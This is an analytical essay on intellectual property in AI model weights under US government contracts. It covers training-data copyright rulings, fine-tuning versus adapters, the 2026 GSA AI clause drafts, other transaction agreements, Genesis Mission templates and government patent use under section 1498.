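A lab that publishes its weights gives up secrecy. If it has no copyright in them either, its licence may bind only the people who accept it, as a contract. The defence department gets unlimited rights in publicly available material under the noncommercial clause, but a published model that qualifies as commercial software would come with its own licence.

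Title to the weights is also less valuable because the other rights are weak. A patent or copyright owner can sue a stranger who never signed a contract, but a trade secret owner generally has to show that the stranger acquired, used or disclosed the secret improperly. If a contract gives an agency title to the weights but leaves the only copy on the lab's servers, the agency can sue the lab for breach of contract, but it cannot run the model without the lab's help and may never find out what the lab has done with the file.

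An agency with its own copy and a broad licence would be in a stronger position, even without title. Both sides would need confidentiality terms that specify who may hold copies, where they may keep them, who may access them and when the copies must be deleted. These terms protect the lab from a leak by the government, and the government from a lab that keeps using a model it was supposed to give up.

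### Other people's rights in the training data

A lab cannot pass on rights it does not have, and authors, publishers and others may have claims on the material it used for training. If a model's weights contain copies of their works, delivering the weights could itself infringe copyright.

Two European courts reached different results on this question in November 2025. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator were not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it, because the weights did not store or reproduce the photographs. A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of nine German song lyrics, because simple prompts could reproduce the lyrics. It also held that the legal exception for text and data mining did not cover this memorisation.

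Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the facts. Getty's argument did not depend on showing that the weights contained its photographs, while the Munich court had evidence that the models had memorised particular lyrics. In a pre-publication report of May 2025, the US Copyright Office took a similar view to the Munich court, concluding that copying weights may infringe copyright if the model has memorised protected expression. A weights file could therefore be a copy of some works used in training but not others, and the lab may not know which works it copies.

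In the United States, much of the litigation has been about whether training is "fair use", which needs no permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on training with books. The judge in the Anthropic case also held that the company had no fair use defence for building a library of pirated copies, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The judge in the Meta case stressed that his decision rested on the evidence the plaintiffs had presented. In February a judge in Delaware had rejected the defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where the developer had used a legal publisher's material to build a competing research tool.

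Privacy law can also create claims. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If a model is not anonymous, handing over its weights may also mean handing over personal data.

Government contracts leave contractors to deal with these uncertainties. Under the Department of War clause, a contractor may not include anyone else's copyrighted material in what it delivers unless it obtains a suitable licence for the government or the contracting officer approves in writing. Officials should approve material without a copyright licence only if nothing else will meet the need, or if the savings outweigh the lack of a licence. Under the civilian clause, a contractor that adds earlier material without permission must identify it and provide a licence. If weights contain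 memorised text, a lab that trained on trillions of words could hardly identify all of it.

A lab that paid for its data may still be unable to share them. A news publisher, for example, might let the lab train its own models on an archive but forbid it to give the archive to anyone else. The lab could perhaps deliver the weights, but not the dataset needed to reproduce them. The National Law Review warns that contractors may discover that they "cannot legally deliver what the contract requires". If the agency later hired another firm to train a replacement on the same archive, that firm would need its own licence from the publisher, even if the agency owned the original weights.

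## Who owns a model that is fine-tuned or improved under a government contract?

A government that wants an AI model for a particular job will often pay a lab to adapt a model it already has, because training a new one costs far more. The existing model is the lab's background IP, and the improvements the lab makes under the contract are foreground IP. The two can be harder to separate in a neural network, the type of program behind today's AI models, than in most technologies, because the new work may be small changes to the same numbers that contain the old work.

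Suppose a US customs agency pays a lab to fine-tune its commercial model on 50,000 past rulings, so that officials can use it to assign tariff codes to imported goods. In training, the model predicts a code from a description of the goods, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct code more likely. After many repetitions the model is good at customs work, but nobody can pick out the weights that hold its knowledge of customs, because each weight affects many answers and each answer depends on a very large number of weights.

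### Changing every weight or adding a file

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, and it produces a new file the same size as the old one. If a weight was 0.5120 before the contract and 0.5123 afterwards, the lab paid for the first figure and the public paid for the 0.0003 difference, but the model uses only the total, 0.5123.

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a separate, much smaller file. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A large model stores its weights in hundreds of tables called matrices, and a typical matrix might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. LoRA represents the changes to that matrix as the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Multiplying them produces a full-sized table of changes, but the lab trains and stores only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers,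 or 0.78% of the original. The lab chooses the 16, which is called the adapter's "rank". A higher rank allows more complicated changes but makes the file larger.

At two bytes per number, the original matrix takes up about 34 megabytes and its adapter about a quarter of a megabyte. When the model runs, the software adds the adapter's changes to the original weights. Removing the adapter leaves the lab's commercial model exactly as it was.

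This separation can be lost when engineers merge an adapter into the base model, which they often do to make the model simpler to run. Merging permanently adds the adapter's changes to the base weights and saves one combined file. The merged model has the same ownership problem as a fully fine-tuned one. A contract that relies on the separation should require the lab to keep the adapter as a separate file, even if it also delivers a merged copy.

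### Can anyone separate the parts?

An adapter should easily count as a separable part under the defence rule on segregability, because it is a separate file whose costs the lab can record separately. If the weights count as noncommercial software and public money paid for the whole adapter, the government would have unlimited rights in the adapter but only restricted rights in a privately funded base model.

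Those unlimited rights may be worth little without access to the base model. An adapter consists of corrections to a particular model's weights, so it does not work on a rival's model with different weights. The customs agency could have the file and unlimited rights to it, but could not use the adapter to classify shipments after its licence to the base model ended.

Full fine-tuning is a harder case. The lab's best argument is that anyone with the original and fine-tuned models can subtract one from the other and get exactly the part the public paid for. The government could reply that the table of differences is as large as the model and does nothing by itself, unlike the subroutine in the regulations' example. If the government is right, the fine-tuned model has mixed funding, and the government would get government purpose rights in all of it, then unlimited rights after the standard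 five years.

The lab would keep its rights in the original base model, but those rights would protect the lab less, because a competitor free to use the fine-tuned version would have little need for the original. A model fine-tuned on customs rulings, for example, can still write code, translate and answer general questions.

The choice between the two methods therefore affects the parties' rights as well as the model's performance. A lab that wants to protect its base model has good reason to offer an adapter and argue that the adapter is a "minor modification" of a commercial product, and that its usual licence therefore still applies. An agency that wants to change suppliers later would prefer a complete model it can run itself. The parties need to settle this before training starts, because separate cost records are difficult to reconstruct afterwards.

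### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) has tried to allocate rights in customised models directly, without a funding test. Its clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, went through three versions in 2026. GSA released the first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March as part of a planned update to its government-wide contracts for commercial products. It published a revised draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) on 17 June and invited comments until 3 August.

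GSA announced the final text on 28 September, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a class deviation (RGO-2026-01), to be followed by formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that officials could use the clause before the effective date and may add it to existing contracts.

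The March draft gave the government ownership of every "Custom Development". The term covered modifications, configurations and enhancements that the contractor made specifically for the government, and expressly included changes to a model "as a result of model training or fine-tuning". The contractor or its AI supplier kept the underlying system and base models, but could use a custom development only to perform and support the contract unless the contracting officer approved another use in writing.

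The March draft reverses the usual American arrangement by giving title to the government. It also goes further than unlimited rights, which leave the contractor free to sell the same work to others. The lab could not reuse the customs model for a shipping company, even if the lab had paid for part of the fine-tuning.

The June draft kept this approach to custom work but changed other terms. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the draft's narrower licence and its protection of contractors' IP. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains how the definitions changed again in the final text.

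| Issue | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The contractor or its supplier keeps it | Contractors keep their own IP, according to PSC | Will mentions no change |
| Custom development | The government owns it and has exclusive use of it | The same | Will mentions no change |
| Background | Work that predates the contract, or that the contractor developed independently without using the government's confidential information | "Background Data" covers only material that predates the contract | Also covers material the contractor developed independently of the contract |
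| Government data | The government owns them; the contractor may use them only for the contract | The same in substance | Hosting, support and security firms may also have access, but only as far as the contract requires |
| Outputs | The government owns them, including logs and synthetic data | The same, even if an output draws on Background Data | The definition excludes the underlying Background Data, other firms' proprietary data and technical system information |
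| Licence to use the system | Irrevocable during the contract, for any lawful government purpose | Narrower, according to PSC | Will mentions no change |

A news report that mentions no change is weak evidence that the June wording stayed the same, and GSA did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison. A lab should therefore check its own contract for the terms on base models, custom development and the licence.

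#### What the March licence allowed

The March licence was "irrevocable" only while the contract lasted. During that time, officials and their contractors could use the system for any lawful government purpose and connect it to other government systems. The lab's discretionary policies were not a permitted reason for the system to refuse a request, but the lab did not have to retrain the model or change its weights to comply.

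That term would have let the government override a lab's usage policy without owning any part of the model. Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists it among the terms GSA dropped in June. A lab may care as much about such a term as about ownership, because the term determines what customers can make the model do.

### What ownership of a custom model would be worth

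The two drafts show how an agency can own a fine-tuned model and still be unable to use it. At the end of the contract, the contractor had to delete all custom developments from its systems, including backups, unless an official told it otherwise. If the agency had not already taken a copy, the model would no longer exist.

The March draft required open formats for custom developments, but it required export tools only for government data and content. The June draft also required tools to help the agency move custom developments to another service. The agency would still need the base model to use an adapter, though, and under the March draft its licence to the lab's system ended with the contract. After that, the agency would own and possess the adapter but have no right to run the model it was made for.

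Full fine-tuning would have created a conflict under the March draft, which let the contractor keep its "base models" but required it to dedicate any "customized or enhanced models" to the government's exclusive use. The fully fine-tuned customs model is arguably both. The lab could refuse to hand over the file because it contains the base model, and the agency could demand it because it is a customised model. The draft had no rule for deciding between these claims.

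The ownership wording was also weak for custom developments. Both drafts provided only that the government "will own" them, whereas the contractor assigned its rights in government data, and in improvements and derivative works based on them, "effective immediately upon creation". A lab could cite *Stanford v. Roche* to argue that "will own" is only a promise to assign later, at least for custom work not derived from government data. An agency that wants to be certain of title should use the immediate wording for both.

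Many companies that sell AI to the government build their products on another company's model, so they might have no rights to assign. In the March draft, the contractor purported to assign even rights that its supplier had obtained, which it could not do without the supplier's agreement. The June assignment covered only the contractor's own rights. If a separate lab does the fine-tuning, the government needs that lab to sign the assignment or to assign its rights to the contractor first.

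Even a well-drafted title to an adapter may not be useful for long, because labs replace their models often and an adapter made for one model will generally not work on its successor. The March draft asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to give the agency 30 days with both versions before replacing a major one. The customs agency would then have to fine-tune the successor, and for that it would need the 50,000 rulings more than the old adapter. Clean, well-labelled data may well be the most valuable thing the agency owns, since it can use the data with any supplier's model.

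An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, would avoid much of this dependence. If the model's licence allowed it, the agency could download the base model, run it with the adapter on its own computers and hire anyone to maintain it. The final clause makes this harder because prime contractors must pass its foreign-control requirements down to developers of open-weight models. There is an exception for fully open models, whose developers also publish their code and training data. A contractor using an open-weight model may therefore need assurances from a developer that has no contract with it and no reason to reply.

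### What contractors objected to

The March draft drew immediate criticism, partly over who would own customised systems. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) warned contractors about the government's claim to customisations and the short time they had to respond. GSA had released the draft through its contract-update process rather than formal rulemaking.

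The most detailed objections to the June draft are in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The coalition represents firms that sell commercial products and services to the government, so its members would gain from narrower terms, but some of its points are persuasive.

GSA's June definition of Background Data missed anything a contractor developed with its own money after signing the contract. A lab that built a new reference library for its commercial customers halfway through a customs contract, and then let the customs model search it, would have had no clear protection for the library. GSA closed this gap in the final text by adding material the contractor developed independently. Horizon Europe's definition of background has the same gap.

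A related objection was that the June version would have given the government ownership of anything the system generated for it, even an answer that reproduced the contractor's own reference material. An official could then have transferred the contractor's property to the government just by asking a question about it. The final definition excludes the underlying Background Data, so officials can still use the answer, but the contractor keeps ownership of any reference material it contains.

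The coalition also objected that custom development was defined too broadly. During the customs project, the lab's engineers might write a template for classifying documents, or a test for catching invented citations, and want to use them with other customers. The coalition feared that the government would own these too and that the lab would need written permission to reuse them. It proposed that the government take unlimited rights instead of title, and that contractors remain free to use the work for any purpose. Participants in GSA's July listening session also thought the definition was too broad, according to Alston & Bird, a law firm.

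This proposal would return custom work to something like the ordinary civilian rule. That makes sense for templates and software tools but is much riskier for the model itself. If the lab could sell the fine-tuned customs model, an importer could question it repeatedly to learn which descriptions get a lower duty. Unlimited rights would not help the agency prevent this. A better division would give the government exclusive use of models trained on its confidential data and leave general tools with the contractor.

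*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the firms that criticised the June draft. Their complaints included other issues, such as the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the draft's "unbiased AI principles". An Nvidia executive argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

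#### What GSA changed and what it kept

GSA accepted much of this criticism. In the final text, the clause applies when the government buys an AI system, or a product in which a language model is a material feature, and the model handles government data. It does not normally apply when a contractor uses AI only internally. Subcontractors have to comply if they handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia asked for. GSA also removed most of the wording on unbiased AI, and now requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model respond factually. If an order is terminated for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25% of the order's value.

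The final text kept the basic structure. The clause still overrides conflicting terms in a lab's commercial licence, and the prime contractor is still responsible for carrying it out. The government may still run its own tests on the model. It may now suspend use at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

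### How contract work could reach the next commercial model

Contract work can improve a lab's other products even if the lab never reuses the customised model. The lab might train its next model on the customs agency's documents, on the customised model's answers or on synthetic data based on either. Its engineers might also apply what they learned on the project.

The March draft expressly prohibited using government data to train, fine-tune or otherwise improve a model for other customers. The June draft barred contractors from using the data to improve their products, inform their strategy or benefit other customers, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026). The White House policy of April 2025 already had a similar aim.

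A lab could also collect the customised model's answers and train its next commercial model to imitate them. This technique, called distillation, could transfer much of the skill without copying any weights or agency documents. Both drafts prevented it by counting outputs as government data.

The government could also use its ownership of outputs to help replace the lab. It might give a competitor thousands of the customs model's answers and ask it to train a substitute. Many labs' commercial terms forbid customers to train competing models on outputs, but the GSA clause overrides conflicting terms. The drafts did not address this use directly, so a lab that wants to prevent it should ask for an express restriction in its order. The contract's terms on permitted and forbidden uses matter more than the government's title to the outputs, which would not be a strong argument by itself because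 purely machine-generated text probably has no US copyright.

Synthetic data can be harder to trace. Suppose the lab asks the customs model to write 100,000 imaginary shipping records that name no real company. Both drafts counted synthetic, anonymised and derivative data as government outputs if the system generated them in performing the contract, so removing the names would not have freed the lab to train on them. But if the lab's engineers wrote imaginary records from public tariff schedules, using a different model and no agency data, the drafts would probably not have covered those records, even if the project had given the engineers the idea.

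#### What engineers learn

The clause is least effective at controlling lessons learned. An engineer on the customs project might discover that the model confuses two units of weight, or that fine-tuning works better if the hardest examples come last. Both lessons could improve the lab's next model without revealing anything about the agency.

Read literally, the drafts could have prevented the lab from using even these lessons. A contractor could not "derive benefit from" custom developments for any other purpose, and the government owned feedback about the system, including automatically generated feedback. The lab could not use that feedback to improve its products if the feedback included government data and confidential information. The coalition complained that a contractor might discover a defect during government work and be unable to correct it for anyone else. This could make everyone's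 software less safe, including the government's. The case for letting labs fix general faults is strong as long as the repair uses no agency data.

Usage records raise a different problem, because a harmless-looking record can reveal what an agency is doing. IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026) contrasts how fast a system processes a query with a sudden rise to thousands of queries from a defence agency. The June draft protected technical records containing "government usage context" but did not define the phrase. An article in Lawfare pointed out that the missing definition affected what vendors could do with what they learned from government use.

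The final text defines government usage context as records that exist because the government used the model, and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. Officials must consider records together as well as individually. The number of words in one customs query would reveal nothing, but a month of such records might show that the agency had begun to investigate steel imports. According to Will, the definition resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, proposed at the July session.

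The definition covers records, so it does not clearly cover what an engineer remembers. A broader rule would also be hard to enforce. An agency cannot tell from a new model's weights whether the lab used a lesson from the customs project, and it may not be able to tell whether the lab trained on the agency's files. It has to rely on the lab's training records and the lab's promise to delete the data.

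Deletion requirements also have limits. Both drafts required contractors to delete "derivatives" of government data. If a lab broke the rules and trained its main commercial model on customs rulings, that model might count as a derivative, but the lab could not find and erase the few changes that came from the rulings. It might have to go back to an earlier version and repeat months of training. Keeping government data out of the commercial training system is a far more practical safeguard than requiring labs to remove it later.

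### From buying a model to building one

GSA wrote its clause for purchases of AI products, such as chatbots, agents and document tools, not for contracts to build a new frontier model. In a purchase, it is reasonable to start by assuming that the lab owns the base model, because the lab normally finished and paid for it before the contract. If public money pays to train the base model, that assumption no longer settles who owns it.

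Exclusive use would also cost the government much more for a new frontier model than for a customs adapter. A lab can give up the adapter and keep selling its main model, but with the frontier model it would lose a product it might have sold to everyone else. It would probably ask the government to pay for that loss or decline the work.

The revised definition of Background Data is more useful for a development contract because it also covers work that the lab does independently during the project. But GSA's definition mainly covers material that a model consults or incorporates in its answers, so the parties would need a wider one. The contract would need to cover training code, earlier checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and unpublished methods.

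The rules on reuse apply even more directly, because a lab that builds a model for a government will produce large quantities of outputs, synthetic data and test results that it could use to train a commercial successor. If the contract gave the government title to the finished weights but did not mention these materials, the lab could rebuild much of the model's ability in that successor.

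## What can the parties agree in place of the standard US rules?

US law gives agencies several ways to agree to a firm's request for non-standard terms. An agency can change a single licence within an ordinary contract, or use a different kind of agreement to which the Bayh-Dole Act and the data-rights clauses do not apply.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Default owner of new inventions | Government's licence | What is negotiable |
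|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifically negotiated licence | Defence data-rights rules (DFARS) | The contractor | Whatever the two sides write, above a fixed minimum | Rights in data and software, but not the Bayh-Dole patent terms |
| Defence other transaction | 10 U.S.C. 4021 (research) and 4022 (prototypes) | None set by these statutes; in practice usually the company | Only what the agreement grants | Almost everything |
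| Cooperative research agreement with a federal laboratory | 15 U.S.C. 3710a | Whichever side's staff made the invention | Free use for government purposes | Exclusive licences to the laboratory's inventions, and how long results stay confidential |
| Energy Department award to a large firm | Atomic Energy Act and Nonnuclear Energy Research Act | The government | Kept even if the department waives title | Whether the firm gets a waiver, and on what conditions |
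| Contract to run an Energy Department laboratory | Bayh-Dole Act, as extended in 1984 | The operator, if it is a non-profit | The Bayh-Dole licence | Mostly the operator's own contract with the department |

### Rewriting one licence

In a defence contract, the two sides can replace a standard data licence with one they write themselves. Under Department of War rules, they must make the new licence part of the contract and specify what officials may release to outsiders. For software, officials should consider how they plan to maintain the program and how many people will share it.

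Suppose the Army wants to run a lab's privately trained model on 200 servers. If the model counts as software, restricted rights would let the Army run it on only one computer at a time. The lab could allow any number of Army servers if the Army agrees not to show the weights to the lab's competitors. Officials may also negotiate for material in which the government has no rights, so the same agreement could license the weights without settling whether they are software or data.

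An older Department of Defense guide already urged buyers to use negotiated licences more, although these licences do not change the government's rights in patents.

### Other transactions

An other transaction is a binding agreement that is not a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. NASA made the first ones after its founding statute was passed in 1958, and Congress gave the defence department similar authority in 1989, according to the Department of Defense (2017). Section 4021 now covers research, and section 4022 covers prototypes, which can include software. In June 2025, for example, the department announced a $200 million prototype agreement with OpenAI for frontier AI.

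Neither the Bayh-Dole Act nor the defence statutes on technical data apply to these agreements, according to a Mondaq article on the department's guide for officials. In an ordinary contract, the regulations give the government a licence if the parties use the standard clauses. But if an other transaction does not mention a licence, the government may get only the permission a court is willing to imply.

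Kelly (2019), in a paper for practitioners, calls the agreements "catnip for technology companies" because they can protect a firm's existing IP and let it keep the benefits of new work. The department advises its negotiators to balance each side's investment and risk, according to The Government Contractor, a legal periodical. A company that has spent billions on a base model can therefore reasonably argue for giving the government narrower rights than a company that has only an idea.

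An other transaction can even leave out the government's march-in rights, as Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine agreement of July 2020 did. The government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses. Pfizer had paid for its own development, so the government was closer to an advance customer than a research funder. The terms would be much harder to defend if public money had paid for the research.

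### Working with a federal laboratory

Under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and data to a joint project but cannot pay the partner. The partner can contribute these resources and money. Each side normally owns what its own staff invent, and the partner gets an option on an exclusive licence to the laboratory's inventions in an agreed field.

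The statute also requires the laboratory to keep the partner's existing trade secrets confidential. The laboratory may withhold the project's results for up to five years if they would have been a trade secret had the partner supplied them. During that time, the public cannot get them through a freedom of information request, even if public employees produced them. This period is short compared with the life of a power station, but most AI models stop being competitive before it ends.

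A firm can instead pay an Energy Department laboratory to do the work. The Department of Energy's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), an order approved in August, allows this if the work does not make the laboratory compete directly with American companies. The department's lawyers approve any waiver of the government's patent rights in these projects.

### Where the government starts with title

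Two statutes make the government the first owner of inventions from Energy Department contracts. Section 152 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers inventions useful in producing or using nuclear material or atomic energy. Section 9 of a 1974 act on non-nuclear energy research covers the rest. The Bayh-Dole Act overrides both statutes for small firms and non-profits, so the two now apply mainly to large companies.

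A large company can ask the Department of Energy to waive the government's title to inventions before the work begins, or later for a particular invention. The company's patent clause is written for a company without a waiver. If the department grants one, its lawyers substitute other terms, according to the department's *Intellectual Property Provisions (GDLB-821-US)* (2022). The government still keeps a licence and can, in some circumstances, require the company to license the invention to others.

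The Department of Energy grants waivers. Its *Standard Intellectual Property (IP) Provisions for Financial Assistance Awards* (2023) records one for the United States Advanced Battery Consortium, a research group set up by American carmakers. The award also let the consortium protect some of its data, but not general test results, evidence of progress towards the department's targets or research data it published.

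#### Atomic-energy inventions

Section 152 can give the government title to any invention made under a contract or other arrangement with the department, even if the department paid nothing. If a large AI company used its own funds to devise a new way of controlling a reactor during such a project, the government could own the invention. The Atomic Energy Act also forbids patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons.

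Secrecy rules can also change who holds the files. Under template agreements the department published in 2026, a company that produces information about making or using special nuclear material, such as plutonium, must submit it for a classification review and restrict access to it for up to 90 days. If the department decides the information is classified, the company must hand it over. An AI company might therefore own a model's weights but lose the right to keep them on its own servers.

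#### The companies and universities that run the laboratories

Contractors, including universities and private companies, run almost all the Energy Department's national laboratories. A 1984 law gave non-profit operators the Bayh-Dole right to elect title to inventions made there, while commercial operators rely on waivers. A university that runs a laboratory may therefore own what its scientists invent, although the government owns the building and pays the salaries.

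An AI company that works with a national laboratory has to negotiate with this operator as well as the department. It should also check what happens if the department hires a new operator. The department's current template for joint AI projects binds the operator's successors to its obligations.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to build AI for scientific research, on 24 November 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the programme's ambition to that of the Manhattan Project but does not copy the wartime policy of government title. It left ownership to the energy secretary, who had to set "clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections" and commercialisation, including for innovations from AI-directed experiments. The secretary also had to write standard agreements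 for sharing data and models.

The Department of Energy signed up partners before it published detailed terms. It announced agreements with 24 organisations in December 2025 (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*) and launched a public-private consortium in February 2026. A $293 million funding call followed. Climate Solutions Law (2026) advised applicants to address IP in multi-party collaborations.

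On 2 July the Department of Energy posted its template agreements for that call (*Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612*, 2026). By October it had selected 297 projects across the programme (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were putting $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into the consortium (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026).

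#### Who owns the model under the templates

The templates are unusually useful because they explicitly cover model weights. They define "AI Artifact" to include datasets, code, prompts, outputs and models, with their architectures and weights. They also define "data" as recorded information in any form, which avoids most of the argument over whether weights are software.

Each party owns the artifacts it develops alone, and the parties jointly own what they develop together. For fine-tuned models, the template offers three choices:

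- The party that did the fine-tuning owns the new weights, but any use remains subject to the base model's licence.
- The parties own the new weights jointly, subject to the licences needed to use any background IP.
- The national laboratory owns the architecture and training code, and the company owns the weights for the particular task. Each licenses the other for government purposes and for the project.

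Suppose an AI company fine-tunes its commercial model on a national laboratory's battery experiments. The first choice suits the company best. Under the second, the laboratory would own a share of the new weights but might be unable to run them after the project, because its licence to the company's background material is revocable and covers only the project. Any later use needs a separate agreement. The third would suit the company only if the laboratory had designed the model, because frontier AI companies are unlikely to give away their own architectures.

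The parties then choose who may deploy the model. In one version, the company may deploy it in the United States. The department and the laboratory keep a permanent licence, but for two years after the project they may not distribute the model's unpublished parts outside the government, except in confidence to support contractors and laboratory operators. In the other version, the department and the laboratory's operator may deploy the model, and the company may share it only with its own support contractors. A company that chose the second version could be unable to sell weights that it developed alone and owns.

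#### Secrecy, patents and foreign buyers

The government gets unlimited rights in everything delivered under the "open" data terms. Under the "proprietary" terms, the company can protect the curated data and the new model for a fixed period, after which the government gets unlimited rights in them too. This period is five years in the template for sharing data with a laboratory.

The proprietary terms provide a notice that protects privately developed data "other than computer software". They also define privately developed software, but provide no notice for it. Read literally, they would give the government unlimited rights in a base model that an AI company delivers as software. The broader definitions in the main agreement might protect the company, but it should not have to rely on them. It could ask for an express exception, or avoid delivering the base model.

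The patent terms are fairly strict, even though the award is an "other transaction". The company keeps title to its inventions, but the department has kept its licence and march-in rights. If the company breaks its promise to manufacture in the United States, the department can take title, without compensation, to every invention made under the award.

For inventions made with AI, the templates only partly fulfill the order. The patent terms use the ordinary definition of a subject invention, which probably excludes a method with no human inventor. The data terms would cover a written record of that method as an AI output, but they do not specify which party "developed" the output if the company's model directed an experiment on the laboratory's equipment.

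Another clause requires the company, for two years after the agreement ends, to get the department's written approval before giving unpublished results to a foreign-controlled firm, even one from an allied country. The company may still license the results to the whole world for free. Unless export or safety rules prevent it, the company could publish the weights for anyone to download, but it would need approval to sell them privately to a Canadian manufacturer.

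One version of the laboratory agreement aims at publication. The parties promise to claim copyright in everything they generate, including the model weights (although copyright in weights is doubtful), and to release it under an open-source licence.

The method of payment can also affect the company's legal risk. If the department pays by milestone, the company certifies that *to its knowledge* the model infringes nobody's IP. The version of the agreement that reimburses costs leaves out that qualification. A company that trained its base model on material from the web would be wise to ask for the "to its knowledge" wording.

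### What the public gives up for flexibility

The argument for negotiated terms is that some firms would otherwise refuse the work. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) accepts that flexibility may help the defence department attract companies that do not usually work for it. But the department does not track the information needed to show whether the agreements work as intended. Officials told GAO that they have less oversight of a contractor's costs under these agreements than under standard contracts, and many projects switch to standard contracts for production.

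Critics argue that agencies give away too much. In 2020 Knowledge Ecology International, which has filed several march-in petitions, obtained Covid-19 research contracts made as other transactions and complained that the contracts weakened or removed the Bayh-Dole safeguards. For an AI project, losing march-in rights would probably matter much less to the agency than losing its licence or the right to receive the files.

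Standard clauses do not guarantee those rights either. In a separate review, GAO (2025) found that staff on weapons programmes do not always plan properly for the data rights they need. None of the five programmes it examined fully met the department's IP policy, according to MeriTalk. MeriTalk also reported that the department's inspector general found the Air Force had no reasonable assurance that it had obtained the rights it intended.

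These findings weaken the critics' comparison, since the public often doesn't get the full benefit of the standard terms. But they provide little support for flexibility, because officials who have trouble using a ready-made clause are unlikely to do better when they have to write their own and negotiate it with a technology company's lawyers.

The balance may be moving further towards contractors. In November 2025 the defence secretary announced that the department would soon require officials to use other transactions and similar agreements whenever feasible. JD Supra's *The Rise of OTA in Defense Contracting, Part 5* predicts that this will give contractors more leverage over data rights. The policy also weakens the original justification for these agreements, because firms that already accept standard terms will be able to ask for better ones.

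An agency has the most leverage before it signs the prototype agreement. If the prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, it can give the same company the production work without another competition. By then the agency may have no other supplier.

If a prototype agreement gives the government few rights, a later standard contract may not widen them. The defence rules treat development as privately funded if its costs were not charged to a "Government contract". A company might argue that an other transaction is not a "Government contract", so the public money spent on the prototype gives the government no wider rights. The government would answer that the agreement is still a contract, even if it is not a procurement contract. The parties can avoid this dispute by stating in the prototype agreement which rights the government will have in production.

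## What can a government do when it lacks a licence, the files or the know-how?

An agency that negotiated too few rights can often use the technology anyway and pay for it later. US law makes this fairly easy for patents and copyright and harder for trade secrets. But a legal right to use the technology doesn't help an agency that never received the files, or whose staff don't know how to use them.

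### Using a patent without permission

A patent owner can normally ask a court to stop an infringer, but not when the infringer is the US government. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498 (*Patent and copyright cases*), an owner whose patent the government uses without a licence can only sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The same rule protects a contractor that uses the invention "for the Government" and with its "authorization or consent".

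Congress extended the rule to contractors in 1918, after the Supreme Court let a patent owner sue a shipbuilder building destroyers for the navy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) argues that without this protection, private lawsuits could interrupt government supplies, and contractors would charge more to cover the risk of triple damages.

Section 1498 matters most for background patents, because the government already has a free licence to subject inventions. Suppose the Army wants a second lab to maintain a model, and the work requires a method that the first lab patented with its own money. The Army can authorise the second lab to use the method, and the first lab can claim a reasonable royalty from the government. Unlike march-in, the authorisation does not let the second lab sell the method to the public.

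The protection also covers research and development. In *Arlton v. AeroVironment*, the Federal Circuit held that a company was immune from a patent suit over work it did under federal small-business research contracts, according to Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Clarifies Patent-Risk Boundaries in Government-Sponsored R&D* (2026). But section 1498 excludes claims arising in a foreign country, so an American agency could not rely on it for work its contractor did on an ally's servers.

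#### The Moderna appeal

A dispute over Covid-19 vaccines may decide how far the contractor's protection extends. In August 2020 the US Army ordered vaccines from Moderna under a contract that authorised the company to use any US patent to do the work. The Army eventually bought just over 500 million doses for about $8.2 billion. Arbutus and Genevant, which held patents on the technology for delivering such vaccines, sued Moderna in Delaware.

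The judge accepted that the government had authorised the infringement, but held that section 1498 covered only the roughly six million doses given to federal employees. The other 494 million were for the public, so in his view Moderna had not made them "for the Government".

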